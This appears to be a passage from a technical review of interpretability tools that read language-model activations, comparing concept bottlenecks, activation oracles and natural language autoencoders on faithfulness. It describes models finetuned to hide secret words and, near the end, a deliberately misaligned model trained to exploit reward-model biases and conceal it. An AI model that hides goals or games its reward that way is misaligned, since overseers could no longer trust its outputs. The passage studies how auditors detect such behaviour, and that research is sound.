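The shuffled version shows most directly whether the answers come from the subject model or from the decoder's own knowledge. For countries, LatentQA gave the subject model's learned answer 3% of the time and the stereotyped answer 94% of the time. For example, it would usually say that Mohammad Aziz was from Pakistan when the subject model had learned that he was French.

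When only the subject model had been trained on the fantasy facts, the verbaliser's accuracy was zero on all six attributes, although the subject model could complete sentences about the same people with 50% to 92% accuracy, depending on the attribute. When only the verbaliser had been trained on the facts, its accuracy was 27%, even though the subject model was an ordinary Llama. A faithful verbaliser would have answered that the subject model had no such information.

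The 27% is more damaging than the zero. The zero may be an omission, because the activations for a sentence that contains only a name may not include the facts. A verbaliser that misses facts is less useful, but its other answers could still be true. The 27% shows that the verbaliser also reports specific facts that the subject model doesn't have. It was right about as often when the subject model had the facts (24%) as when it didn't, so a correct answer was no evidence that the subject model had them.

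Some of the 27% is probably guesswork, which is no more faithful to the model's state than remembering facts. The experiments with extra verbaliser training used 200 people but at most ten values per attribute, so a verbaliser that had learned only the possible values would get about 10% right by chance, and more if some values were common.

Later readers have done better at this kind of test. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, rebuilt the shuffled version with 100 people and tested readers trained on about a million varied examples, but never on the finetuned subject models. Accuracy was about 14% for the open models, against 5% for an untrained reader, and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. They point out that the subject models' knowledge was fragile, with over 80% accuracy on open questions but near-chance accuracy on yes-or-no versions, so even a perfect reader might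 not have scored much higher.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides clearer evidence that a verbaliser can use the activations. It applies one unchanged verbaliser to three finetuned copies of the same model, each trained to hint at a different secret word without saying it. The verbaliser gave a different answer for each copy even though the prompts were identical, so neither the text nor the verbaliser's own knowledge can explain the difference. However, finetuning a model on one secret may leave an unusually strong trace, so the secret is probably easier to read than an ordinary belief.

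None of these readers had a sparse bottleneck. Their results show that a reader can read the subject model's own knowledge, but also that good answers aren't enough to show that it is doing so.

### What a sparse bottleneck changes

A sparse bottleneck should make it harder to reconstruct the input text, because the encoder discards most of each activation. But the concept lists have enough capacity to encode the whole input, so it is unclear how much harder. Training Li and colleagues' reconstruction model on a PCD's soft tokens would show how much of the text can be recovered.

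The list can also help a person notice inferences that the decoder made itself. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, a post about the same work as the paper by Karvonen and colleagues, describes a subject model that has registered several facts about a user but has not inferred that the user is Irish. A powerful decoder might make that inference itself and report it as the subject model's belief. If a PCD's list contained "Dublin" and "hurling" but nothing about nationality, a person could suspect that the decoder had made the inference, although TopK might instead have dropped a concept for Irish users.

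However, the bottleneck does nothing to the decoder's own knowledge, and a shorter list may even lead to more guessing. If $A$ and $B$ are two possible answers and $z$ is the concept list, a decoder that weighs its evidence correctly follows Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{p(A \mid z)}{p(B \mid z)} = \frac{p(z \mid A)}{p(z \mid B)} \times \frac{p(A)}{p(B)} .$$

The last factor is the decoder's prior. Suppose it starts with a 70% probability that a user who asks about hormones is a woman, but the system prompt has led the subject model to treat the user as a man. If the list is ten times as likely for a man as for a woman, the decoder's probability that the user is a man rises to 81%. If a shorter list is only twice as likely for a man, the probability that the user is a woman is still 54%. The decoder would then write "female", and the answer would look as certain as one based on strong evidence.

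Finetuning can strengthen this habit. The encoder is frozen at that stage, so some training questions will be about attributes that it dropped. On those questions, the decoder does best by favouring the most likely value given everything else. Bauer and colleagues similarly criticise the LatentQA training data, whose answers they think are often hard to retrieve from the activations. They had a language model write new questions about the later part of a chain of thought. The answers had to be hard to infer from the earlier text but plausibly available in its activations. Changing only this dataset raised their oracle's overall score from 0.244 to 0.310, where zero is chance. A PCD could also be trained on examples where the correct answer is that the concepts don't show the attribute.

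This is only an argument so far. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of whether a PCD makes more unsupported claims when its list is shorter. Huang and colleagues varied the bottleneck and counted successful answers, but they did not count invented details.

The closest experiment uses written text as the bottleneck. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to reconstruct the source text from a single activation without seeing any question, and a separate frozen model then answers from that reconstruction. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this scored 0.61, compared with 0.49 for the best verbaliser that sees the question. Readers can also check whether an error was already in the reconstruction. But the first model is a language model, so it can still invent details in the reconstruction. The score also rewards recovering the input,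 so this experiment treats text inversion as the goal rather than a flaw to control for.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

Four controls would help show where a PCD's answers come from. The last compares the decoder's answers before and after the subject model learns new facts.

| Control | If the answer stays the same | If the answer changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask the question without the prompt's concepts | The question and the decoder's knowledge are enough | Something in the concepts mattered, possibly just the input text |
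| Supply concepts from a different prompt | The answer doesn't depend on this activation | The decoder uses the list, perhaps only for its topic |
| Remove one concept and ask again | The decoder didn't need it, or other concepts duplicate it | The answer depended on that concept |
| Finetune the subject model on facts the decoder lacks | The decoder relies on its own knowledge, or the encoder missed the facts | If it now matches those facts, it contains information from the subject model |

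Asking a decoder the same questions without the model's activations, or the concepts derived from them, can show what it answers from its own knowledge. The conference paper *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* recommends making this a standard check. Its forum version, *current activation oracles are hard to use*, tried it on topics that Chinese models censor. On questions about Falun Gong and Tiananmen, the oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. Huang and colleagues don't report this check for their PCD, and it would be useful for their work on refusals. When they asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, it cited legal liability about half the time. A language model might say the same without any concepts, since the question already suggests self-interest. Concepts from a neutral greeting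 would make a better baseline than blank soft tokens, which would be unfamiliar to the decoder.

Swapping the concepts works best as a control when the two prompts are closely matched. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested written explanations of activations with pairs such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They measured how many times more probable a judge found the correct answer with the matching explanation than with the other one. Within a few hundred training updates, this ratio rose from roughly 2 or 3 to between 3 and 11. But an explainer can pass this control and still invent most of its details. In the four publicly released systems they tested, more than 75% of the claims had no support in the source text or contradicted it.

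A stricter control keeps the words the same and changes only the subject model's state, which also rules out text inversion at those words. The forum post reports this test on 54 short pieces of reasoning that could follow either a complete problem or one with missing information. The oracle gave the same classification either way in 53 cases. Huang and colleagues came closest to this control in the injected-concept experiment, where the greeting and the question never changed. That experiment is the best evidence that a PCD's decoder reads its concepts, but it doesn't show what the decoder does when the concept list lacks the answer.

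Researchers have tested the effect of removing concepts from classifiers with concept bottlenecks. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares removing the most important concepts with removing random ones that also favoured the prediction. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) makes a similar comparison in a classifier of emotions in text. In that study, removing random concepts lowered the probability of the chosen label by only 0.001 to 0.002 on average, so nearly all of the difference came from the targeted concepts.

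The same test would be easy to run on a PCD. If the 16 columns were perpendicular and equally weighted, removing one would leave a sum with a cosine similarity of 0.97 to the original, so the decoder's input would stay close to those it was trained on. The experimenter would need to remove the concept at every token where it appears, along with any near-duplicates. If removing "contracts" changed the answer no more often than removing a random active concept, "contracts" would be poor support for that answer. Huang and colleagues matched answers to concept labels but don't report removing concepts.

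PersonaQA tests readers without a bottleneck by finetuning the subject model on facts the decoder has not learned, but nobody appears to have tried this on a PCD. The fantasy version would be a poor choice, because a dictionary learned from web text is unlikely to have a concept for Braiseroast. The shuffled version is fairer, because the dictionary probably has concepts for France and Pakistan, and only the subject model has learned which one goes with Mohammad Aziz. Scoring the answers against both the shuffled facts and the stereotypical ones would show how often the decoder follows the subject model and how often it follows the stereotype.

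Asking the same question repeatedly can't replace these controls, because a strong prior can make the answers consistent even when the decoder gets no information from the activations. In the forum post's arithmetic test, the oracle kept predicting 10 and 12 for every problem, whether the true answer was 138 or −8,369.

### When predicting behaviour is enough

A decoder that predicts the subject model's behaviour on new cases may be useful even if it relies on its own knowledge. For example, an alarm that reliably detects jailbreaks is useful even if it works by recovering the prompt. Huang and colleagues go further and argue that when an assistant succeeds at a verifiable interpretability task, "its competence implies understanding". This argument is more convincing for some of their proposed tasks, such as finding which neurons to disable to remove a behaviour, because the assistant has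 to change the model's internals successfully, than it is for answering questions about a prompt. Li and colleagues' text-only model answered such questions just as well without access to any internals.

Even as a practical defence, the reply works only if the decoder predicts better than a model that reads only the text. Otherwise the text-only model is preferable because it is simpler and takes less compute. Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracle could detect when a model was making things up, but that simple prompting also worked well. Lek and colleagues mention a benchmark, CHIVE, that tests whether interpretability tools improve predictions of behaviour beyond what the original text allows. No CHIVE results for a PCD appear to exist.

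The reply also fails when the new cases differ from the test cases in ways that matter. Suppose a subject model behaves as the decoder would predict in 990 of 1,000 conversations. A decoder that ignored the activations would be 99% accurate and miss all ten exceptions, which might be the only conversations an auditor cares about. Li and colleagues suggest building test sets from inputs on which the subject model and the decoder would answer differently. It would be much harder for a decoder to score well on those using only its own knowledge.

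Some of the decoder's answers can't be checked against the model's behaviour. Running the model shows whether a predicted refusal occurs, but it doesn't confirm an explanation that the model refused because of legal liability.

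## Do the reported concepts cause the behaviour they explain?

In this section, an explanation is "faithful" if it is true of what drives the subject model's behaviour. A PCD's concept list and its decoder's answers are evidence only about what the model's activations contain. Confirming that a model refused because of legal liability also requires evidence that the model used that concept in refusing.

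### Presence and use

In the worked example from the first section, the activation was $(2,\ 1.5,\ 0)$, and TopK kept "contracts" and "money" but dropped "law". Suppose the model's later layers use only the second entry, so that its tendency to answer "yes" is $F(a) = a_2$. "Money" has a score of 2 but points along the first entry, so removing it doesn't change $F$, whereas "law" does affect the answer even though TopK dropped it. A probe for money would still be perfectly accurate, the concept list would include it, and a decoder that reported it would be right about the activation, but all three would mislead someone who wanted to know why the model answered "yes".

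For small changes, removing a concept with score $z_i$ and direction $v_i$ lowers the output $F$ by about

$$z_i\, v_i \cdot \nabla F(a) .$$

The score measures how strongly a concept is present, and the second factor, $v_i \cdot \nabla F(a)$, measures how sensitive the output is to that concept's direction. TopK ranks concepts by score alone.

Researchers have long known that probes can detect features a model doesn't use. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites studies in which probes found such features, and others in which probes decoded information accurately even from randomised embeddings. A PCD has the same weakness, since its pretraining doesn't test whether the subject model uses a concept.

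### The refusal audit

Huang and colleagues used the concept list to check the decoder's claim that legal liability was a reason for many of the subject model's refusals. The model itself usually cited the user's safety. The decoder cited liability about half the time, and a concept whose label mentions legal contexts was among the most active for 48 of the 50 harmful requests.

They regard the label match as independent evidence because a separate process wrote the label. But the decoder reads the same concepts that the labels describe. If the legal concept were active for an irrelevant reason, it could produce both the label match and the decoder's answer.

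The concept was active on 48 of the 50 harmful requests, but how much this shows depends on how often it is active on unrelated prompts, which the paper doesn't report. If that rate is 5%, the concept is about 19 times as common among the harmful requests, which would be striking. But if the concept mostly activates on full stops, which its label also covers, the rate could be above 90%, and the audit would show almost nothing.

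Even a concept that is about law might not represent liability. Most of the requests are for help with crimes such as robbery and fraud, so the concept may only represent that the request is for something illegal. A model whose behaviour depended only on people's safety could represent that too. Comparing these requests with lawful ones about legal matters, such as drafting a lease, would show whether the concept just represents legal topics in general.

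Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to design an experiment that shows why a model refused. In the main text, they claim only that legal concerns are present in the model's representations. In the introduction, they suggest that these concerns also influence its behaviour, but the audit didn't test this.

### The decimal audit

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often compares decimals incorrectly, for example answering that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When Huang and colleagues asked the decoder about the model's non-numerical concepts, about 30% of its answers included times and dates. Date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Reading the numbers as dates would explain the error, because September 11 comes after September 9.

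The evidence is stronger here because Kevin Meng and others at Transluce had already tested the effect of changing the model. In 2024, they found that neurons related to dates contributed to these errors, and that suppressing those neurons corrected the errors. Nobody has reported a similar result for the legal concept.

However, this earlier experiment supports the explanation more than it supports the PCD. Four of the PCD paper's authors had worked on it, so they already knew the answer when they chose the question. A language model might also guess "dates" from seeing 9.11. The paper doesn't report how often date concepts are active when the model compares decimals correctly. If they are active about as often then, their presence alone can't explain the errors. The experiment also suppressed individual neurons, not the PCD's date concepts. A natural next step would be to suppress those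 concepts and check whether the errors disappear.

### Changing a concept inside the subject model

The direct test is to change the activation and let the rest of the subject model run as usual. With an SAE, an experimenter can remove concept $i$ by replacing $a$ with $a - z_i v_i$, or strengthen it by adding more of $v_i$. If dates cause the decimal errors, removing the date concepts should make the model more accurate, and adding them to comparisons it gets right should cause new errors. Removing a random active concept of similar strength should have neither effect.

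Such a test can still leave the meaning of a concept uncertain. If removing the "legal" concept made Llama comply with harmful requests, we would know that the concept matters for refusals, but not whether it represents the developer's liability or the illegality of the request.

It also isn't obvious which direction to remove for a PCD. An SAE's $W_{\text{dec}}$ gives each concept a direction in the activation, but a PCD has only the row that detects the concept and the column meant for the decoder. Removing the activation's component along the row can go wrong, though it seems reasonable.

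Suppose the model represents dates along $(1,\ 0)$ and prices along $(0.6,\ 0.8)$. A row that detects dates without interference from prices must be perpendicular to the price direction, such as $(1,\ -0.75)$. An activation containing only dates is $(1,\ 0)$, and removing its component along that row leaves $(0.36,\ 0.48)$. This is 0.6 times the price direction, so the edit removes dates but adds prices. It would be safer to estimate the direction to remove from pairs of matched passages, as Huang and colleagues did for their injected concepts.

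### An intervention test of stated reasoning

In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (September 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues applied this kind of test to the reasoning that models write before they answer. They ran each model twice per question, once answering directly and once writing out its reasoning first. They used the same SAE to encode the activation at the answer position in both runs, and kept only questions on which the two answers agreed.

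Let $S_\cap$ be the set of concepts active in both runs. Wang and colleagues removed all of them from the direct run and measured how much the probability of the answer $\hat{y}$ fell:

$$a' = a - \sum_{i \in S_\cap} z_i v_i , \qquad \Delta p = P(\hat{y} \mid a) - P(\hat{y} \mid a') .$$

A large $\Delta p$ means that the direct answer depended on concepts that were also active after the written reasoning. The experiments covered five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B, on four sets of maths, logic and science questions.

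Removing the shared concepts had a large effect, while removing the same number of random concepts active in only one run had almost none, even when the overall change was the same size. Removing extra unshared concepts along with the shared ones made little further difference.

However, the amount of overlap between the two runs poorly predicted this effect. When the overlap was above its median, the effect was above its own median 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The PCD audits also rely on a match, between the decoder's answer and the concept labels. The two kinds of match aren't the same, but this result is a reason not to treat either as a substitute for an intervention.

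The effect also varied by layer: it was generally largest in the middle-to-late layers, and in Llama-3.1-8B it was concentrated in just a few. Intervening only at layer 15, where the PCD reads, could therefore miss a concept that matters at other layers. Some of the important shared concepts also never appeared in the model's written reasoning.

$\Delta p$ is still a rough measure of whether stated reasoning is faithful. Wang and colleagues removed the shared concepts together, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. Some may represent the format of the answer, such as that a multiple-choice letter comes next. Removing these would lower the answer's probability even if the written reasoning had nothing to do with the decision. Removing the same number of the strongest concepts had a slightly larger effect than removing the shared ones, so the shared concepts may matter partly because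 they are strong.

### Why interventions can mislead

Removing a concept that the model uses may have no visible effect if there is a backup pathway. Suppose a model refuses whenever its scores for "danger" and "liability" add up to more than 1, and each score is 2. Removing either concept leaves a total of 2, so the model still refuses, although both concepts contributed. Similarly, if an experimenter removes a concept at one token, attention in later layers can bring in the same information from other tokens.

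A similar problem occurs when the dictionary splits a concept. "Dates" might be spread over separate concepts for months, calendars and September 11, and removing one leaves the others. An experimenter can remove the whole group, but a larger edit is more likely to remove unrelated information or produce an activation unlike any the later layers normally process. The model's behaviour could then change because the edit damaged the model, even if the concept was irrelevant.

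An experiment that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that a concept is unused. A positive result is more convincing if the behaviour changes in the specific way that the explanation predicts. For example, if date concepts cause errors in decimal comparisons, suppressing them should improve those comparisons without changing how the model handles other arithmetic. Damage to the model is unlikely to produce that pattern.

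### Choosing concepts by their effect

Instead of testing the listed concepts afterwards, a system can choose them by their estimated effect on the output. TEXTER, a method for image classifiers presented at CVPR 2026, does this before it produces any words. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, encode the classifier's features with a TopK SAE and give each concept $j$ a contribution score for the predicted class $c$:

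$$s_j = z_j \cdot \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\partial F_c\!\left(\tfrac{m}{M} z\right)}{\partial z_j} .$$

Here $z$ contains the concept scores and $F_c$ is the classifier's output for the class. The formula multiplies a concept's score by the output's average sensitivity to it as all the scores rise from zero to their actual values. TEXTER keeps the six concepts that contribute most and generates an image that activates them strongly. It then uses CLIP to find the three phrases that best match the image, from about 130 candidates for each class.

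Given a photograph of a cat among cushions, the earlier method Text-To-Concept explained the prediction "cat" with "cushions", because it described the whole image. TEXTER gave "whisker spots", which sounds like a better reason, but language models had written the candidate phrases after being told the class, so even a random choice would often sound sensible.

Most of the evidence for TEXTER measures how well its phrases match its own synthetic images, which gives it an advantage over other methods. Those images preserve much of what the classifier responds to. One transformer assigned the original class to 99% of the synthetic images made with the SAE, compared with 11% of those made without it. For another network, however, adding the SAE lowered this figure from 79% to 48%.

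The supplement to *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) describes a more direct test. A segmentation model finds the part of the image that each phrase describes. The test then gradually adds that part to a blank image, or deletes it from the original, and tracks the classifier's score for the class. The table shows averages over five classifiers.

| Method | Score as the region is added (higher is better) | Score as the region is deleted (lower is better) |
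| --- | --- | --- |
| Random phrases | 0.455 | 0.305 |
| Text-To-Concept | 0.458 | 0.308 |
| TEXTER | 0.485 | 0.275 |

TEXTER did better than both alternatives on all five classifiers, but the differences are small. Text-To-Concept did no better overall than choosing phrases at random. The test changes a region of the image, not a concept inside the classifier. According to the supplement, "cat body" and "striped pattern" cover much the same region, so the test can't show which one the classifier used.

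A PCD could rank its concepts in a similar way. In the worked example, if only the second entry of the activation affects the output, the estimated effects are 1.92 for "contracts", 1.5 for "law" and 0 for "money". The list would then contain "law" instead of "money". However, someone would have to choose which output to explain before the encoder made its list, and that would undo much of the benefit of hiding the question from the encoder.

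### Building the concepts into an image classifier

Another option is to make the model compute its output from the concepts, as Koh and colleagues did with hand-picked ones. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) does this with learned concepts. It inserts a TopK SAE into a trained image classifier and discards whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, so the later layers receive only the concepts.

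They also use a special kind of network, called B-cos, in which the layers have no bias terms and act on each input as a matrix that depends on that input. If $u$ contains the concept scores, the output for class $c$ is exactly

$$L_c = \sum_k \tilde{w}_{c,k}(u)\, u_k ,$$

where each term is one concept's contribution. The same property lets them trace each concept's activity back to individual pixels.

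The contributions always add up to the output, but they don't exactly predict the effect of removing a concept, because the weights $\tilde{w}$ depend on all the concepts and removing one changes the contributions of the others. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore tested removal directly by deleting concepts in order of their contribution. The class score and overall accuracy fell faster than when they ordered the deletions by other measures of importance. At one layer, accuracy collapsed after only a few deletions, because a small set of concepts contributed to every decision. Their measure still outperformed the others when they protected those concepts from deletion.

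In one example, the classifier wrongly classified a basketball photograph as volleyball. Concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to both classes, which helps explain the mistake. The concepts' names are less reliable than their contributions, since an automatic labelling method named the limb concept "flexible".

Adding the SAE to the B-cos networks lowered their ImageNet accuracy by less than 3 percentage points. The guarantee applies only to networks built this way.

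### Building the concepts into a language model

Steerling-8B, a model built by Guide Labs, applies a similar idea to text. It is a diffusion language model, which means that it fills in masked tokens, here in blocks of 64, instead of always writing the next one. As *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes, a concept module between the last transformer layer and the output splits the final vector $h$ into three parts:

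$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon .$$

The first part, $\hat{k}$, is a weighted sum of directions for over 33,000 named concepts. The second, $\hat{u}$, is a similar sum for about three times as many unnamed concepts that the model learned for itself. The remainder, $\varepsilon$, is what these two leave out. After the final stage of training, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active at each token.

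The output layer is linear, so the score of any token $y$ splits exactly into the same three parts:

$$\ell_y = \hat{k}^\top W_y + \hat{u}^\top W_y + \varepsilon^\top W_y .$$

Deleting one concept's term just before the output layer, while keeping the rest fixed, changes the score by exactly that concept's contribution. Neither a PCD nor an SAE attached to a finished model guarantees this.

But the guarantee covers only the last step. The transformer layers before it work as usual and may already have determined the behaviour. For example, a refusal concept could raise the score of "sorry", and the sum would show this but not why the concept became active.

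The remainder also means the module isn't a strict bottleneck. The three parts always add up to $h$, so in normal use the output layer receives the same vector as it would without the split. Only the training pushes information into the concepts, for example by randomly dropping the remainder. Guide Labs kept the remainder because a version without it performed much worse.

To measure how much the concepts carry, they calculate

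$$\frac{|\hat{k}^\top W_y| + |\hat{u}^\top W_y|}{|\hat{k}^\top W_y| + |\hat{u}^\top W_y| + |\varepsilon^\top W_y|} ,$$

which averages 0.876 for the finished model. This doesn't mean that people can read 87.6% of each prediction, because the figure counts named and unnamed concepts together, and the unnamed share could be large. The absolute values can also hide cancellation. If the named concepts add 5 to a token's score, the unnamed ones subtract 5 and the remainder adds 1, the measure is 91%, although the final score of 1 equals the remainder's contribution.

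Named concepts can also leak. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The concept's name would be incomplete even though its contribution to the output would be correct.

### Side effects and costs in Steerling-8B

The concepts inside the model were not easy to control at first. After the main training run, adding a concept's direction made the generated text express that concept more strongly than prompting for it did (1.07 against 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 2). But the text was of much lower quality (0.97 against 1.59), and about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly Guide Labs injected them.

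Removing a concept also had side effects. When Guide Labs subtracted a concept for publishing from the output scores, the scores of publishing words fell, but those of unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoint" rose because these words pointed in the opposite direction to the concept. Guide Labs now lowers only the scores of words that match the concept. This produces better text, but it is no longer a simple test of what happens without the concept.

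They then trained the model to respond to injected concepts and to use words associated with them. In a shorter trial run, this improved the strength of the concept and the quality of the text. This training also makes injection weaker evidence about ordinary behaviour, since the model may respond because it was trained to, rather than because it normally relies on that concept. Measuring the concepts' contributions in text generated without injection avoids this problem.

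The main extra work came before training, when an automatic system labelled over a trillion tokens of text with concepts. The module accounts for about 4% of the model's parameters. In smaller models, adding it shifted the relationship between compute and performance by a roughly fixed amount, with no sign of a penalty that grows with scale. Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute, although differences in data and training methods also affect this comparison.

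This approach can't explain a conventionally trained model after the fact, as a PCD is meant to. A combined system could give a PCD-style decoder the active concepts from a model like Steerling-8B, along with each concept's contribution to the next token. The decoder's answers could still be wrong, but a reader could check whether the concepts behind them had affected the model's output.

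## How does a concept list compare with free text, and with no bottleneck?

The two main alternatives to a PCD are giving the reader the whole activation and replacing the list of concepts with a few paragraphs of English. Both can express things that no dictionary entry covers, but their individual claims are harder to check. In this section, "faithful" means true of what the subject model represents. We note where an experiment instead tests what drives the model's behaviour.

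### Readers with no bottleneck

LatentQA and Activation Oracles are language models finetuned to answer questions about raw activations. An Activation Oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens. After the second layer, the system changes the vector $r$ at each placeholder to

$$r' = r + \lVert r \rVert\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert} ,$$

where $h$ is the subject model's activation. This gives the added vector the same length as the one already there. LatentQA trains on questions about instructions that the reader can't see. According to Bauer and colleagues, the standard recipe for oracles adds yes-or-no classification tasks and the prediction of tokens before or after the activation.

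The wording of a question can change the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles for Claude Opus 4.6 and found that simple rewordings raised or lowered their scores by about 10%. On a query about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced a fabricated explanation about how memorable a brand name was. They found such errors harder to interpret than errors in unprompted text, because an oracle can build a plausible answer around the question. Their oracles were trained to answer questions on a single narrow dataset, which probably made both problems worse.

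Better training improves the oracle's answers. With all their changes, Bauer and colleagues raised their oracle's overall score from 0.244 to 0.435, although they call the gain in capability marginal. Its score for giving concrete answers instead of vague ones rose from 0.076 to 0.205. Supplying more activations also helps. When they asked why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 from the final token's activation and 2.10 from the last 50, which was higher than the same model scored when reading the full text. Even the improved oracles often hallucinate.

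More training on the model an oracle has to read can also make the oracle worse. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, finetuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play a game in which each copy gave hints about a secret word without saying it. They then trained oracles on the activations of these copies. An oracle trained on the "leaf" model became worse at finding "leaf". The table shows how often each kind of oracle recovered the secret from models that gave hints freely and had trained only on the game.

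| Oracle trained on | Exact word | Word or close associate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
| A model with the same secret | 35% | 51% |

Simple probes could still find the word inside the oracles that failed to report it, so the information had reached them. All the oracles did worse on models trained to refuse questions about the secret, and the differences between them were smaller.

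The blind spot probably arose because the secret was present throughout the oracle's training, so mentioning it never helped to distinguish one example from another. A PCD could develop the same problem. If a subject model represents a secret at every token, a concept for it doesn't help predict which suffix comes next, so pretraining does little to make the encoder include it. An SAE can absorb a constant direction into its offset $b_{\text{pre}}$, so that the direction never appears on the list. But if the PCD's encoder does include the concept and only the decoder doesn't use it, a person can still see it in the concept list, which an Activation Oracle doesn't have.

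### Written text as the bottleneck

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is an autoencoder whose middle layer is English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in May 2026. A verbaliser reads one activation $h$ and writes an explanation $z$ of fewer than 500 tokens. A second model, the reconstructor, reads only $z$ and tries to rebuild $h$. Both start as copies of the subject model, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced $h$. Training minimises

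$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_h\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot \mid h)} \left[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert_2^2\right] ,$$

where AV is the verbaliser and AR the reconstructor. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert_2^2} .$$

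An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never been given a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The team therefore begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and describes what a language model might be thinking about at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

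The verbaliser is then trained with reinforcement learning, because the error signal can't pass back through sampled words. In the open-model version, the verbaliser writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes the ones with smaller reconstruction errors more probable. The reconstructor trains on the same explanations by ordinary regression. A penalty also keeps the verbaliser close to the style it had after the warm start. In early runs without the warm start, the text sometimes became garbled even as the FVE rose. The finished NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

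That leaves an error of 0.2 to 0.4. The small Gemma SAEs mentioned earlier left 0.28 with 32 active concepts. The models and measurements differ, so the comparison is rough. It suggests that several hundred tokens of English may rebuild an activation no better than a few dozen concepts, though text has an advantage in what it can express.

### What free text gains

An NLA's explanation can include a particular king's name or a quoted phrase, whereas an SAE usually has only a broader concept such as Korean history. Text can also show who owes money to whom, which an unordered set of concepts can't. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) describes SAEs and probes as limited to a fixed inventory, so an idea outside it can't appear in the explanation.

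NLAs were also tested on combinations of activations, which they had never seen in training. For analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", the activation for "man" was subtracted from that for "king", and the activation for "woman" was added. At the most informative position, 80–87% of the explanations named the target word (here, "queen"), while almost none named the subtracted word. In other tests, the NLAs worked on lightly finetuned versions of their original models without retraining. The difference between a finetuned model's activations and the original's was enough to recover most secret words, although NLAs were worse than the best specialised methods at detecting broader misalignment.

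Free-text explanations can also reveal information that the subject model doesn't report when asked. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had Qwen3-8B guess the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book, and the native language of an essay writer. For almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately when given NLA explanations of a few activations than when given the passage itself. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, was much more accurate with the passages alone, so an auditor with access to such a model might not need the NLA for these questions.

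The verbaliser doesn't need a question to write an explanation. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts, and the NLA explanations mentioned Russian long before the reply began. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to training examples with prompts translated into English but responses left in another language. An auditor using an oracle would have had to think to ask about Russian, and the oracle could then have guessed the answer from the question.

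Editing the text also gives a way to test what drives the model's behaviour. In one experiment, the explanation of an activation suggested that Opus 4.6 planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The experimenters changed the rabbit-related words to their mouse equivalents and gave both versions to the reconstructor. With $\Delta$ as the difference between the two reconstructions, they changed the activation to

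$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert} .$$

When $\alpha$ was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". The steering worked about half the time, and some of the lines were strange. In another test, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations made the model more likely to give an odd number. However, its behaviour on this prompt was brittle, and the result did not seem to replicate through the public interface.

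A PCD has no equivalent, since its columns are for the decoder, not the subject model. But Šekrst and Geld point out that the edit carries its own content into the model, much as a changed prompt would. The experiment shows that this kind of state affects the choice, but not that the state is a belief about rewards. It could instead be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

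### An audit in which SAEs did not help

The most direct comparison between text and a dictionary is an audit of a deliberately misaligned version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the models that score responses during training. Developers then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because, according to the study, reward models scored such recipes higher. To succeed, an auditing agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases, not just that it added chocolate to recipes.

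Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA and an SAE on general text at the same layer, without the fictional documents. Agents with the NLA could identify the cause even without access to the model's training data. SAEs didn't reliably help in any condition. They had concepts for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias itself.

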